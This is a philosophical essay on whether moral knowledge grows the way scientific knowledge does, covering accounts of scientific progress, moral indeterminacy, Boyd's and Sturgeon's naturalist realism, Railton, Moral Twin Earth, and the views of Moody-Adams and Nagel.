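# Moral Progress, Scientific Progress and Moral Indeterminacy

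## What is meant by progress and by indeterminacy

Moral progress is change that makes things morally better. Two hundred years ago, families in China bound the feet of millions of girls, wrapping them tightly to keep them small. The practice has been unheard of for decades, and *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the philosophical literature, lists its end alongside the abolition of chattel slavery and votes for women. Most people today would call the change progress. Philosophers ask whether it is the same kind of progress that science makes, where later generations know things that earlier ones did not. They also ask what follows if some moral questions have no answer.

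When foot-binding ended, at least four things may have improved: beliefs, concepts, conduct, and institutions such as laws and marriage customs. Parents who had thought binding proper may have come to think it wrong, and families stopped doing it. To take a different example for concepts, people who have the fairly recent concept of "sexual harassment" can recognise and report an injustice that was hard to put into words before. Any of the four can improve without the others. A government can ban a practice that most of its subjects still approve of, and parents can think binding wrong but continue because they fear that nobody will marry a girl with natural feet.

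It is not obvious whether progress in moral beliefs or progress in moral practices comes first. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams defines the first as a deeper grasp of moral concepts people already have, and the second as putting that grasp into effect. Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices* disputes the suggestion that insight comes before practice. Sauer and colleagues likewise report an argument that people often adopt progressive values only once the change is under way.

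A claim of progress also assumes a standard. Liberti (2025), in *On the Relation between Epistemic Progress and Moral Progress*, breaks such claims into parts: who has progressed, in what matter, along what dimension, and according to which moral theory. For the end of foot-binding, these might be Chinese families, their treatment of daughters, the amount of injury they inflict, and any theory on which needless injury is bad. Without a moral theory, one could report that the injuries decreased but not that this was progress.

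Philosophers disagree about which changes count as moral progress. On the broad conception, any morally desirable change counts, whatever its cause. On the narrow conception, only some do. The best-known narrow account is Buchanan and Powell's *The Evolution of Moral Progress*. In the section *What Is Moral Progress?*, they reserve the term, in its fullest sense, for changes that improve people's moral capacities or come about through their use. These capacities include moral reasoning, moral motivation and the ability to follow norms. When a tyrant dies of cancer, the world gets better without anyone having exercised them. The long fall in European murder rates from about 1450 is a harder case. Buchanan and Powell attribute it largely to states becoming better at keeping the peace, which would make it progress only in the broad sense. The end of foot-binding is progress on both conceptions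 if campaigners persuaded parents that the practice was cruel, but only on the broad one if parents merely needed daughters who could do heavier work.

On the narrow conception, a gain in moral knowledge is not necessarily moral progress. Buchanan and Powell suspect that better moral concepts and reasoning are progress in knowledge, and become moral progress only when they lead to better compliance with norms, better motives or more virtue. *The Concept of Moral Progress* (Albersmeier 2022) similarly separates moral progress from "mere ethical progress", and Lumer's *Moral Progress* distinguishes improvement in moral theory from practical moral improvement. Moral knowledge, meaning justified true belief or understanding about what is right, wrong, good or bad, can therefore grow while conduct stays the same.

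### Four accounts of scientific progress

Scientific progress also needs defining. John Dalton thought atoms were indivisible. J. J. Thomson then found electrons inside them, Ernest Rutherford proposed that most of an atom's mass is in a nucleus, Niels Bohr revised Rutherford's model, and Erwin Schrödinger proposed a fully quantum theory in 1926. Nearly everyone regards each step as an improvement. Yet every theory before Schrödinger's is strictly false, and his may be too, so progress cannot simply be the discovery of true theories. In *Scientific Progress*, Dellsén uses this history to introduce four accounts of what the improvement consists in.

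Karl Popper held that science gets closer to the truth. His definition of closeness failed because it could not rank two false theories, which the atomic case requires. Ilkka Niiniluoto and Graham Oddie repaired the definition. Let C* be the complete true description of the world in some language, and let Tr(T, C*) be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well theory T matches C*. Replacing T with T′ is progress when Tr(T, C*) < Tr(T′, C*). Nobody knows C*, so scientists can only estimate Tr(T, C*). They work out how well T matches each possible complete description of the world, weight each result by the probability of that description given their evidence, and add up the weighted results.

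David Miller objects that the ranking can depend on the language in which the theories are stated. Suppose three claims, a, b and c, are all true. One theory denies only a, and so makes one mistake, while its rival denies all three. If both theories are restated in terms of a, "a and b are both true or both false" and "a and c are both true or both false", their content is the same, but the first theory now makes three mistakes and its rival one. On the moral counterpart of this account, progress would be a body of moral opinion coming closer to the moral truth. On most present views, people who allow foot-binding only where it does not cripple are wrong, but less wrong than people who think it a duty. The worry about language also applies here, since moral vocabulary has changed a good deal.

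Alexander Bird holds that science progresses when it accumulates knowledge, which requires true beliefs supported by evidence. His main example is René Blondlot, a French physicist who believed in "N-rays" because of unreliable observations. If N-rays had happened to exist, Blondlot would have added a truth to science, but Bird thinks it would be odd to call that progress. Since nobody can know a falsehood, Bird has to explain how false theories can contribute to progress. He answers that a false theory can have true consequences, and that scientists can come to know more of those. The moral counterpart is a growing stock of moral truths that people believe with good reason. Someone who concluded that foot-binding was wrong through confused reasoning would not have added to that stock.

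Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan defined scientific progress without referring to truth. On Laudan's account, science progresses when its theories solve more problems, or more important ones, and leave fewer unsolved. For example, Bohr's model of the atom explained why hydrogen emits radiation at certain fixed wavelengths, which Rutherford's could not. Removing a conceptual problem, such as a contradiction within a theory, also counts. Scientists judge what is a problem and what solves it by the standards of their own research tradition. Laudan thought this a merit, because nobody can check directly whether a theory is true. Bird saw a serious fault in it, because a theory could then get credit for solving a problem that has no basis in reality. The medieval scholar Nicole d'Oresme, for instance, believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds, and a theory that explained how would have counted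 as solving a problem.

Philip Kitcher has developed a moral counterpart to Laudan's account. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Progress* explains, Kitcher takes the original problem to be "altruism failures", situations in which members of a group ignore one another's interests or desires. Rules that make up for these failures let groups cooperate, and progress consists in rules that do this better. The account doesn't appeal to any independent moral truth. But the objection to Laudan from Oresme's goat can also be raised in ethics. To a family convinced that a daughter with natural feet would never marry, foot-binding was a solution, and anyone who calls it a bad one has to say whose problems count.

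Finnur Dellsén proposes that science progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain, or reliably predict, more of the world than before. In 1905 Albert Einstein explained Brownian motion, the jitter of small particles in a fluid, with a theory of heat that was still speculative. Dellsén counts this as progress, though Bird's requirement of justification seems to rule it out. He would not count the discovery that births outside Berlin's hospitals rise with the local stork population, which is knowledge but explains nothing. In *Understanding scientific progress*, Dellsén (2021) revises his account and ties progress to the publication of results that make it possible for anyone to understand more. Moral understanding would mean grasping why an act is wrong well enough to apply that grasp to unfamiliar cases. In *Knowledge Versus Understanding*, Bodlović and Kudlek (2025) treat knowledge-based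 and understanding-based accounts of moral progress as the two main rivals in current discussion.

Whether a change counts as progress can depend on which of the four accounts is used. Suppose that binding really is wrong, and that a village gives it up, and comes to think it wrong, only because visitors laughed at it. The villagers' opinions have moved closer to the truth, but they are not knowledge in Bird's sense, since ridicule is poor evidence. If the change ended quarrels in the village, it can count as progress on the problem-solving account. If none of the villagers can say what was wrong with binding, their understanding has not grown. The question "does moral knowledge grow as scientific knowledge does?" therefore has more than one meaning. All the accounts except the problem-solving one also require, at least roughly, that there be some moral truth for opinions to approach, for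 people to know, or for an explanation to get right.

### Indeterminacy and what it is not

A question is indeterminate when no fact, known or unknown, settles its answer. One possible example is the question of which day a fetus first has full moral status, meaning the same claim not to be killed that an adult has. *A Moral Vindication of Roe v. Wade* notes arguments that place this status at conception and others that deny the fetus any moral status throughout pregnancy, some of which also deny it to newborns. The example assumes that the fetus lacks full moral status on the first day of pregnancy and has it on the last.

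Dougherty's *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics* shows why moral status is difficult to determine in the intermediate stages of development. He imagines a zygote growing in an artificial incubator and asks whether its status rises above that of a cat at one particular millisecond. If a single millisecond can never make the difference, then reasoning forward from the single cell, one millisecond at a time, leads to the conclusion that one may kill a three-year-old child rather than a cat. That conclusion is unacceptable, so the reasoning must contain a mistake. One possibility is that development includes borderline cases. On day 100, perhaps, the sentence "this fetus has full moral status" is neither determinately true nor determinately false. *Foetal Personhood, Vagueness and Abortion* quotes Judith Jarvis Thomson, who thought the prospects for "drawing a line" in fetal development were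 poor, but also that little about abortion depended on it.

Uncertainty differs from indeterminacy because there may be a first day, say day 98, that nobody has identified. A person who is uncertain can assign probabilities to the candidate days and look for evidence to narrow them down, but if the matter is indeterminate, there is no such day to find. It is hard for people to tell which of the two they face, and some philosophers think that vagueness is always a form of ignorance. On their view, there is a precise day, but people cannot discover it.

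Disagreement about a question does not show that it lacks an answer. If one doctor says conception and another says birth, one of them may be right. Indeterminacy can also exist where nobody disagrees. Dougherty gives the example of a one-year-old cat that is losing interest in string. Two people who both call it a borderline kitten do not agree that it is a kitten, but they do not contradict each other. Scientists also have lasting disagreements, and Dellsén, Lawler and Norton argue in *Would Disagreement Undermine Progress?* that progress can continue even as experts disagree more. But they think disagreement makes it harder to tell which changes are progressive.

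A cultural relativist believes that moral claims are right or wrong only by the standards of some culture. One society's standards might give a fetus full moral status at conception and another's at birth. The question of when a fetus gains that status then has two answers, each definite under one society's standards. Indeterminacy is different because it leaves a question with no definite answer. The two can still combine, because a society may never have settled what its own standards imply for a fetus at day 100.

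Underdetermination concerns evidence. Suppose one theory ties full moral status to the capacity to feel and another to the capacity to survive outside the womb. The two might agree on every case about which people are confident, such as the newly formed zygote and the healthy newborn, and both would rely on the same facts from embryology. The available evidence would then not settle which theory is true, though one of them may be, and a new case or a better argument might show which. Even knowing the true theory might not identify the day on which full status begins. If the capacity to feel develops gradually, the theory based on it leaves some days borderline, so a question that was underdetermined can turn out to be indeterminate.

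### Realism, anti-realism and the points of division

Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or feels about them. If it is correct, foot-binding was wrong even where everybody approved of it. Moral anti-realists deny this in several ways. Error theorists hold that moral judgements are meant to describe moral facts but that no such facts exist, so all moral judgements are false. Expressivists hold that a moral judgement expresses an attitude that is more like a wish than a belief about the world. Relativists accept that there are moral truths but hold that they depend on a culture's standards.

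Some writers think that talk of moral progress depends on realism. The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner argued that because realism is false, "moral progress" has no useful meaning, and later softened this to the view that such progress is in the eye of the beholder. Others argue that because the abolition of slavery was plainly progress, relativism must be false. Rønnow-Rasmussen (2016), in *On Locating Value in Making Moral Progress*, finds both arguments too quick. To claim progress is to claim that something has become better, and realists and subjectivists can each explain "better" in their own terms, though this is harder for an error theorist who counts every such judgement false. Realism also does not settle whether moral questions can be indeterminate. Dougherty describes realists who accept some vagueness in ethics, partly to explain why people's moral views fail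 to converge. A relativist whose culture has a rule for everything could think that every moral question has an answer.

Three questions divide the positions on moral knowledge. The first is whether there is anything to discover. Realists believe there is, and error theorists deny it. Constructivists fall between them, because they hold that valid norms are whatever idealised reasoning would produce, and people can be mistaken about what it would produce.

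Scientists can correct errors by experiment. Moral philosophers mostly rely on reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting principles and judgements about cases to each other until they fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Epistemology* records the objection that this method is morally conservative. A letter quoted by Alexis de Tocqueville and retold by Buchanan and Powell shows that the danger is real. In it, an affectionate French grandmother approves of the torture and hanging of villagers who had protested against taxes, and her views may well have fitted together. Buchanan and Powell therefore look to the conditions under which people reason, and expect better judgements where people can answer one another as equals.

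Someone might accept that there are moral truths and that people can find them, but think that some moral questions have no determinate answer. On this view, moral inquiry could succeed completely and still leave moral questions about a fetus on day 100 unsettled.

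## The view that moral knowledge grows as science does

Naturalist moral realists think that people learn about right and wrong in much the way they learn about health. Unlike other realists, they place moral facts among the facts that psychologists, historians and social scientists study. On their view, the wrongness of foot-binding lies in what it does to girls and the people around them, and families could find that out by experience. The best-known defence of the position is Boyd's *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), which Lenman (2013), in *Science, Ethics and Observation*, calls the "classic manifesto" of Cornell realism, a school named after the university where Boyd taught.

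As part of his realism, Boyd holds that ordinary moral reasoning, together with science and everyday observation, is often a reliable way to gain and improve moral knowledge. He claims only to make this plausible to someone who already thinks that science discovers facts about an independent world.

### Harman's cat

Gilbert Harman described the main obstacle in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). A physicist sees a trail in a cloud chamber, a box of vapour in which charged particles leave visible trails, and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of why she thinks so includes a proton, so her observation is evidence that protons exist. A man who turns a corner and sees children set fire to a cat judges at once that they are doing something wrong. Harman thought the burning cat and the man's upbringing were enough to explain this judgement. Whether the act really is wrong seems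 to make no difference. If that holds for all moral judgements, moral opinion could change for centuries without anyone learning a moral fact.

Nicholas Sturgeon, a colleague of Boyd's, replied in 1985 that moral facts often explain things. For example, a historian may say that Hitler ordered the extermination of the Jews because he was morally depraved. Sturgeon proposed a test for such explanations, set out in a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009). If a supposed fact is irrelevant to an event, the event would still have happened, and would have been just as easy to explain, if the supposed fact had been false. But if Hitler had not been depraved, he would not have given the order. If the children had not been treating the cat wrongly (if they had been brushing it, say), the man would not have judged that they were treating it wrongly. Both moral facts therefore seem relevant.

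Sturgeon's example of slavery bears most directly on progress. People had kept slaves for thousands of years before large movements against slavery arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Sturgeon appeals to the claim that slavery in North America was "much worse" than earlier forms in Latin America (quoted in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022*, 2022). He argues that the American anti-slavery movement would have grown more slowly if North American slavery had been less bad. If he is right, a moral fact helped change moral opinion, much as facts about particles help change theories in physics.

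The obvious objection is that natural facts seem enough to explain why people came to oppose slavery. Owners whipped slaves and sold children away from their parents, and saying that slavery was also bad adds nothing to the explanation. To isolate the badness, one would have to imagine a world with the same whippings and sales in which slavery was not bad, and people would presumably have opposed it there too. Sturgeon answers that no such world is possible, because an institution that cruel must be bad. If a sceptic asks him instead to suppose that people's whole moral outlook is mistaken, he replies that a similar supposition would raise the same problem for physics, since a physicist who had learned a false theory of particles would still think "There goes a proton" on seeing the trail.

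The answer about impossible worlds proves less than it seems to, because an astrologer could give the same one. Suppose he holds that every full moon is ominous. Tides run especially high around a full moon, so he can say that if tonight's moon had not been ominous, it would not have been full, and the tide would have been lower. Ominousness then passes Sturgeon's test, but we shouldn't conclude that it affects the tide. In *Moral explanation*, a survey of the debate, Majors (2007) also discusses the test's limitations and argues separately that explanations cannot do without moral properties.

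Naturalists do better with the comparison to health. A doctor can say that a patient recovered quickly because she was healthy to begin with. Her health is just the state of her heart, lungs and so on, but the explanation still adds something, because other patients in rather different bodily states recover quickly for the same reason. Perhaps badness is related to whippings and sales as health is to hearts and lungs. Harman's argument does not rule this out, so it does not refute naturalism. But Sturgeon has not shown that slavery, serfdom and foot-binding share something that "bad" captures and "cruel" or "harmful" does not. To show that, a naturalist needs an account of what goodness and badness are.

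### Reflective equilibrium in ethics and in science

Even if moral facts can affect what people believe, reflective equilibrium looks unlike a scientific method. Nelson Goodman described the idea in the 1950s as a way of justifying logic. He argued that people should change a rule of inference if it leads to a conclusion they cannot accept, and reject a conclusion if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. John Rawls named the method and applied it to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

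Suppose Ruth wants to know when she must keep a promise. She begins with judgements she is confident about, leaving out any that she made in anger or stands to profit from. She thinks it would be wrong to cancel dinner with a friend because a better invitation came. She proposes the principle that one must always keep promises. Then she imagines finding an injured cyclist on the way to dinner. The principle would require her to walk past. She is surer that she should stop than of the principle, so she changes it to "one must keep a promise unless keeping it would leave someone seriously harmed".

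Next she thinks of her promise to her late uncle that she would visit his grave every spring. She had assumed it no longer bound her. Her new principle implies that it does, and when she looks for a reason to make an exception, she finds only that the journey is tedious. This time she keeps the principle and gives up the judgement. She also compares the principle with rival moral theories and with what she knows about how people rely on one another. When all of these fit together, she has reached an equilibrium, though a new case may upset it.

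Boyd considers the objection that Ruth started with moral assumptions and ended with tidier ones, so it is not clear why anyone should think she discovered something. He answers that scientists work in the same way, testing theories by means of other theories. An experimenter who trusts an instrument relies on a theory of how it works. When the theory improves, scientists redesign the instrument, and its new readings may then correct the theory. Scientists' existing beliefs also shape which problems they choose, how they design experiments and which hypotheses they take seriously. Boyd thinks this reliance on existing beliefs makes science more reliable, as long as the beliefs are approximately true.

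The beliefs a science starts from don't have to be very close to the truth. In the seventeenth century, chemists adopted the theory that matter consists of tiny "corpuscles" whose basic properties determine how substances behave. Boyd thinks they were wrong about almost everything else but got enough right to send chemistry in a fruitful direction. He also thinks the theory was a lucky guess, not the product of a general scientific method, and that reliable method in chemistry began with it.

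If Boyd is correct about science, reflective equilibrium is no worse a method in ethics than in science, provided that moral reasoning also started from roughly true beliefs and that something in it plays the role that observation plays in science. Boyd answers that observation itself plays this role in ethics. People observe how others fare, partly through sympathy, and observe themselves through introspection. He compares moral intuitions to a trained physicist's feel for a problem, which is useful but not a foundation for the whole subject.

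In Boyd's view, history also supplies experiments. People could find out how much human beings need art only where some had leisure, and they could see how morally peculiar slavery was only after the first limited democracies. But these experiments are hard to interpret. Boyd wrote in 1982 that the first socialist societies were beginning to provide data on whether equality promotes the human good. Admirers and critics of those societies drew opposite lessons, partly because they already disagreed about what matters. Boyd would reply that background beliefs shape how people interpret any experiment. But that makes it even more important for those beliefs to be roughly right.

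Boyd thinks they were, and that ethics had a better start than chemistry. Human evolution did not guarantee that people would guess correctly about corpuscles, but it is hardly an accident that they can recognise hunger, pain and loneliness in themselves and others. (Other philosophers think the evolution of morality is a reason to distrust moral beliefs.) It also doesn't matter much that most people have held religious views of morality that a naturalist must reject. Before Darwin, nearly all biologists thought God had designed each organism, and they still learned a great deal of anatomy.

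This reply establishes less than Boyd needs. The affectionate French grandmother who approved of hanging villagers for a tax protest probably knew that hanging hurts, but she was mistaken about whose pain mattered. People may have had roughly true beliefs about human needs for thousands of years while being badly wrong about who counts, and watching people suffer does not by itself correct that mistake.

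Science also has a kind of success that ethics can't easily match. Boyd defends scientific realism by arguing that only the approximate truth of the theories behind scientific methods can explain why those methods work. A parallel argument for moral realism would need evidence that moral reasoning works, but Rehren and Blunden argue in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* that nobody yet knows whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. A realist may reply, as Derek Parfit did, that secular ethics is still young. Boyd himself points to what people have learned about their own needs and capacities since ancient Greece. That is real progress, but it is progress in moral knowledge only if goodness is the sort of thing he says it is.

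### Goodness as a cluster

Boyd models goodness on the biological species. Members of a species share many features of body and behaviour, though few members have every one. The features occur together because some make others more likely, or because an underlying process such as interbreeding maintains them all. Boyd calls such a group a homeostatic cluster, after the way a body keeps its temperature steady. Health is another of his examples. A dictionary definition doesn't settle exactly which conditions make a person healthy, and medical research sometimes gives surprising answers.

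Boyd suggests that moral goodness is also a cluster, made up of the things that satisfy important human needs. Besides physical and medical needs, these probably include love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and intellectual life, and recreation. In moderation, these goods support one another. Social arrangements such as mutual respect, democracy, equality, courtesy and access to education also hold them together. An action or policy is good to the extent that it promotes the goods or the arrangements that sustain them. Boyd compares moral choice to car design, where speed, comfort and economy compete. A good engineer balances them, and a better one invents something that allows more of each.

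On this account, the harm of foot-binding goes beyond pain. A girl whose feet are crippled also loses much of her freedom of movement, and with it some control over her life and some of her chances of company and work. The damage spreads because these goods depend on one another. This gives the naturalist a better answer to Harman, since slavery and foot-binding both damage a system of goods that would otherwise sustain itself. Boyd also uses the cluster to explain why rival moral theories agree about nearly all actual cases. Where health, friendship and independence rise and fall together, a theory that gives most weight to one of them will usually lead to the same verdict as a theory that favours another. The theories disagree in the contrived cases philosophers invent, where these goods no longer rise and fall together.

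A cluster has borderline cases. When a new species forms, some populations are intermediate between it and the parent species, and no further research would show which species they belong to. A sharper definition would only hide how species arise. Dougherty (2013) gives a moral example in *Vague Value*. If responsibility consists in rationality, self-governance and the capacity to act on moral considerations, a person with only two of these may be neither clearly responsible nor clearly not. Boyd therefore expects some moral questions to have no determinate answer, and thinks this is as compatible with realism in ethics as in biology.

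Other stubborn disputes persist, he thinks, because moral questions are complicated, the evidence is messy, and powerful classes have an interest in getting the answers wrong. Vasile (2010), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Indeterminacy*, points out that neither explanation can account for too many disputes. If most moral questions are indeterminate, there is little moral truth to know, and we have little reason to trust moral beliefs if most people reason badly about morality. So the realist also needs a good deal of moral agreement, and must show that it comes from contact with moral facts and not merely from a shared upbringing.

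Boyd's argument depends on whether human goods support one another, and he says that his optimism about this is an empirical claim. The claim is most credible within one person's life or a small community, and much less credible between groups. The leisured classes that discovered the value of art were often able to do so because other people worked for them. A slaveholding family might enjoy friendship, education and political freedom, each supporting the others, through the forced labour of people who were denied these goods. Boyd can answer that equality and mutual respect help hold the cluster of goods together, but then he needs a reason to think that goods are less secure in a society that denies them to some of its members.

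### Discontent as feedback

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, proposes such a reason. He begins with what is good for a single person, which he takes to be what that person would want for himself if he were fully informed. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids. If he happens to drink them and feels better, he may start to want them without knowing why they help. A fact about what is good for him has then changed his desires through trial and error.

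Railton thinks something similar happens to societies. On his view, roughly, an arrangement is morally right if people would approve of it when they had full information and counted everyone's interests equally. Suppose a society neglects the interests of its farm labourers. They are worse off than they need to be, and they resent it. They work slowly, run away or riot, and the rest of society suffers too. Rulers and landowners then have a motive to change the rules, even if they care nothing for justice. When they give the labourers more of what they need, the unrest subsides and the new rules last longer. Over many such episodes, societies come under pressure to adopt norms that take more people's interests into account.

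Moral explanations can use the word "ought", as engineering explanations can. A roof may fall in because its rafters were thinner than they ought to have been, given the local snow. "Ought" refers here only to what the roof needed to stay up. Railton thinks a historian can similarly explain a revolt by saying that a regime neglected its subjects' interests more than it ought to have.

But discontent is a poor measure of injustice. It affects the powerful only when the discontented can make trouble. Small children and animals cannot organise, and the girls whose families bound their feet could not rebel. A well-armed regime may find it easier to crush a rebellion than to remove its cause, or may buy off its strongest opponents and leave the weakest as they were. So the mechanism may push societies toward a settlement among those with some power rather than toward impartiality. Railton does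 not claim that the pressure always succeeds. His mechanism reasonably explains why large, useful and unruly groups gained rights, but it does not explain most of the progress in how people treat those who cannot resist.

Railton also accepts that someone can know what is right and not care. He borrows David Hume's example of a "sensible knave", who can tell just institutions from unjust ones as well as anyone and uses the knowledge to cheat more effectively. Some philosophers think that a moral fact would have to give every rational person a reason to act, and conclude that no natural fact could be moral. Railton denies that moral facts must do this, so on his view too, moral knowledge can grow without conduct improving.

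Luco (2019) revives this line of thought in *How Moral Facts Cause Moral Progress*. He focuses on social dilemmas, in which each person gains by acting selfishly but everyone loses if all do so, as when every fisherman on a lake takes as many fish as he can. Luco takes moral facts to be natural facts about what would impartially promote well-being among people in such a situation. He describes a mechanism by which these facts could have caused some morally progressive changes, such as democratic government, the abolition of slavery and the rise of gender equality. He calls the hypothesis credible because it is compatible with research on the evolution of moral thinking and on mass political movements.

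Compatibility is a modest standard that rival explanations can also meet. *The dynamics of moral progress* attributes progress, such as abolition, mainly to changes in the social, economic and epistemic conditions in which people make moral judgements. In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer thinks that social movements, new technology and experiments in living together push societies toward moral improvement, and that this does not require moral facts independent of human minds. He also rejects the argument that societies have converged on the moral truth over history.

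Luco and Sauer could agree about every riot, petition and vote that led to a reform. Luco would still say that a moral fact helped to cause it, while Sauer would say that people's needs and institutions did. Their dispute depends on what moral words refer to. If "right" refers to whatever impartially promotes well-being, then Luco's description is correct and Sauer has mentioned a moral fact without calling it one.

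### Moral Twin Earth

Boyd thinks that "good" gets its reference in the same way as "water". People were talking about H₂O long before they knew any chemistry, because H₂O was what filled their rivers and cups and prompted them to use the word. A term *t* refers to a property *k* when causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with *t* approximately true of *k*. This allows for large mistakes. Newton's followers were talking about mass even though they were wrong about space and time. Boyd argues that human well-being has influenced the use of "good" enough for the word to refer to it. Even the divine right of kings fits this account, since kings could benefit from calling their power a right only because people already connected rights with the satisfaction of real needs.

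Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons attacked this theory in 1991. They adapted Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, XYZ. When people there say "water", they mean XYZ. A visitor from Earth who says "water is H₂O" does not contradict a local who says "water is XYZ", since they are talking about different liquids.

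On Moral Twin Earth, moral words track different properties than they do on Earth. Suppose that people on Earth use "right" in response to whether acts have good results, as a consequentialist theory describes. People on Moral Twin Earth are quicker to feel guilt and slower to feel sympathy, and their "right" tracks whether acts conform to certain duties. Both peoples use the word to praise, to blame and to decide what to do. Someone from Earth says that it is right to kill one person to save five, and someone from Moral Twin Earth says that it is not. By Boyd's theory, they are talking about different properties, and both claims may be true. Horgan and Timmons find this incredible. They say that the two surely disagree, so "right" cannot work as "water" does.

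The objection matters for moral progress even if no such planet exists. Perhaps different properties governed the use of "good" in ancient Sparta than govern it now. If so, part of what looks like growth in moral knowledge would be a change in what "good" refers to. Boyd can reply that translators recognise moral words in a foreign language by their connection with human goods and harms, so no people's word for "good" could be wholly unrelated to well-being. That limits how much the meaning of "good" can differ between two communities, but it does not ensure that they refer to the same thing, since consequences and duties are both connected with human goods and harms.

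Another reply accepts that the two planets refer to different properties but denies that this threatens realism. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) quotes Boyd as saying that each community's subject matter would still be independent of its theories and beliefs. Timothy Williamson gave a similar answer in 2025 to a related case of Sharon Street's, asking why a lack of disagreement should show that the two groups are not both stating mind-independent truths. This reply saves realism, but it also means that each planet could go on learning about its own property forever without either having any claim to be learning *the* moral truth.

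A naturalist who wants a single moral truth can argue that both words refer to the same property. According to reference magnetism, a theory Dougherty describes as promising but controversial, a word's reference depends partly on how people use it and partly on the structure of the world. People who are slightly muddled about which animals are orangutans still refer to orangutans, because that is the natural kind closest to their usage. If goodness is such a kind, people on both planets could be talking about it, with those on one planet making mistakes. The reply works only if one moral property stands out from the rest as orangutans stand out from other apes. Boyd's cluster might qualify, but a system of duties that holds a stable society together might qualify just as well.

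Other philosophers doubt that the thought experiment is good evidence. In *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth* (2016), J. L. Dowell argues that competent English speakers know little, just from being competent, about what words mean in an imaginary language. Her argument weakens the objection to Boyd's theory of reference, but it leaves open whether people on the two planets are talking about the same subject.

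We can also explain the apparent disagreement without supposing that the two words refer to the same property. Two friends may agree on every fact about a restaurant and still disagree about whether to eat there. The visitor and the local may disagree in the same way about whether to kill one person to save five. If so, they disagree about what to do, and neither could settle the matter by learning more about the property that "right" refers to on either planet.

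## The view that moral knowledge grows, but in its own way

Naturalists like Boyd think slavery was wrong whether or not anyone had noticed, much as salt consisted of sodium and chlorine before any chemist knew it. Someone can doubt this comparison and still believe that the abolitionists learned something. Michele Moody-Adams and Thomas Nagel hold that moral knowledge grows as people come to understand moral concepts better or acquire new ones, and Nagel adds that some moral truths have not always been true. Philip Kitcher compares morality to a tool that people invented for living together and have been improving ever since, and he doesn't think they were discovering anything.

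### A fuller grasp of old concepts

In *The Idea of Moral Progress*, Moody-Adams (1999) argues that moral beliefs improve when people deepen their understanding of concepts they already have. Suppose a Chinese father in 1850 thinks cruelty to children is wrong but has his daughter's feet bound. He only needs to see that foot-binding is an example of the cruelty he already condemns, without learning a new principle. Philosophical Disquisitions (2019), a philosophy blog, calls this "semantic deepening".

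Progress of this kind is always local. On Moody-Adams's view, a society can become freer on some conception of freedom, or more equal on some conception of equality, but nobody can say that the world has simply become better. In *Functionalist Conceptions of Moral Progress and the Plurality of Ways of Life*, Sodoma takes from her work the sceptical worry that we may not be able to recognise progress until we know where it is heading. Treating progress as local helps Moody-Adams answer this worry. The father doesn't need any idea of a perfect society to tell that he understands cruelty better than he did, just as physicists didn't need a final theory to tell that Bohr's atom was an improvement on Rutherford's.

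Moody-Adams also thinks that people often fail to take such steps because they would rather not know. That is believable of a father who has heard his daughter crying. It is harder to tell whether someone has deepened a concept or merely changed it. Slaveholders in the American South also appealed to liberty, by which they partly meant the freedom to keep what they regarded as their property. They could have claimed to understand liberty better than the abolitionists. Amanda Roth, whose views Sauer discusses, objects that accounts like Moody-Adams's either cannot distinguish progress from mere change or leave no room for new values.

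Moody-Adams has a fair answer to the first complaint. Unlike the slaveholders' conception of liberty, the abolitionists' could explain why the slaveholders themselves would have hated to be slaves. The second complaint is more serious, because some moral insights seem to need concepts that nobody had in the past.

### Truths that had to wait

Nagel makes room for such concepts in a 2023 book. He is a moral realist who thinks that moral questions have right answers regardless of what people want. Cottingham explains in *Thomas Nagel, Moral Feelings, Moral Reality, and Moral Progress* that Nagel takes moral truths to be truths about what people have reason to do. This makes them different from truths of chemistry, because sodium exists whether or not anyone can form the idea of it, but a reason is always a reason for someone. Nagel thinks a moral reason applies only to people who could have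 come to appreciate it, and what people can appreciate depends partly on the institutions and ideas of their time, so a moral truth can begin to hold at some point in history.

One of Nagel's examples is freedom of expression. The case for it relies on the idea that a government needs the consent of the governed, which Nagel thinks the pre-modern world lacked. Another example is universal human rights. Setiya (2023), in *Reflections of a Moral Realist*, asks how anyone could have conceived of rights owed to individuals beyond their own state's borders before there was a global system of nation-states. On Nagel's view, Greek philosophers who never mentioned such rights were not reasoning badly, because it was not yet true that everyone had to respect them.

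Nagel judges Greek slavery differently. A Greek master could see first-hand what his slave's life was like, and Nagel finds it hard to believe that the Greeks could not sense "something sickening" in this. He therefore thinks that slavery was wrong all along, and that the Greeks should have recognised the injustice of the master's power over the slave.

The two cases are closer than they appear, since many Greek slaves were foreigners captured in war. A master who could see that it was unjust to own a Thracian was already partway to thinking that Thracians have rights. Perhaps the difference is that people need only imagination to see that one man is treating another unjustly, but to see that every human being has a claim against every state, they also need some idea of what states are and what they owe to outsiders. If so, the Greeks could have known that particular masters were acting unjustly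 without being able to state the general principle that a modern lawyer would cite.

Setiya asks why Nagel doesn't simply say that the truth about human rights was there all along, and that earlier people were blameless because they lacked the concepts to see it. Nagel considers this possibility in a footnote. On both this account and Nagel's own, the Greeks could not have known about human rights and were not at fault, and later people needed new concepts to make progress.

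Nagel's and Setiya's views differ on whether past victims had their rights violated. Suppose an ancient king has a poet flogged for mocking him. If the right to free expression began only in modern times, the king may have been cruel but did not violate that right. On Setiya's alternative, he violated a right that neither he nor the poet could have described. People usually think about medicine in a similar way. Doctors who did not wash their hands before anyone knew about germs were not to blame, but they still infected their patients. Nagel can reply that the germs were in the wound whether or not the doctor could conceive of them, but that it is unclear what it would mean for the king to have a reason that nobody in his world could have acted on.

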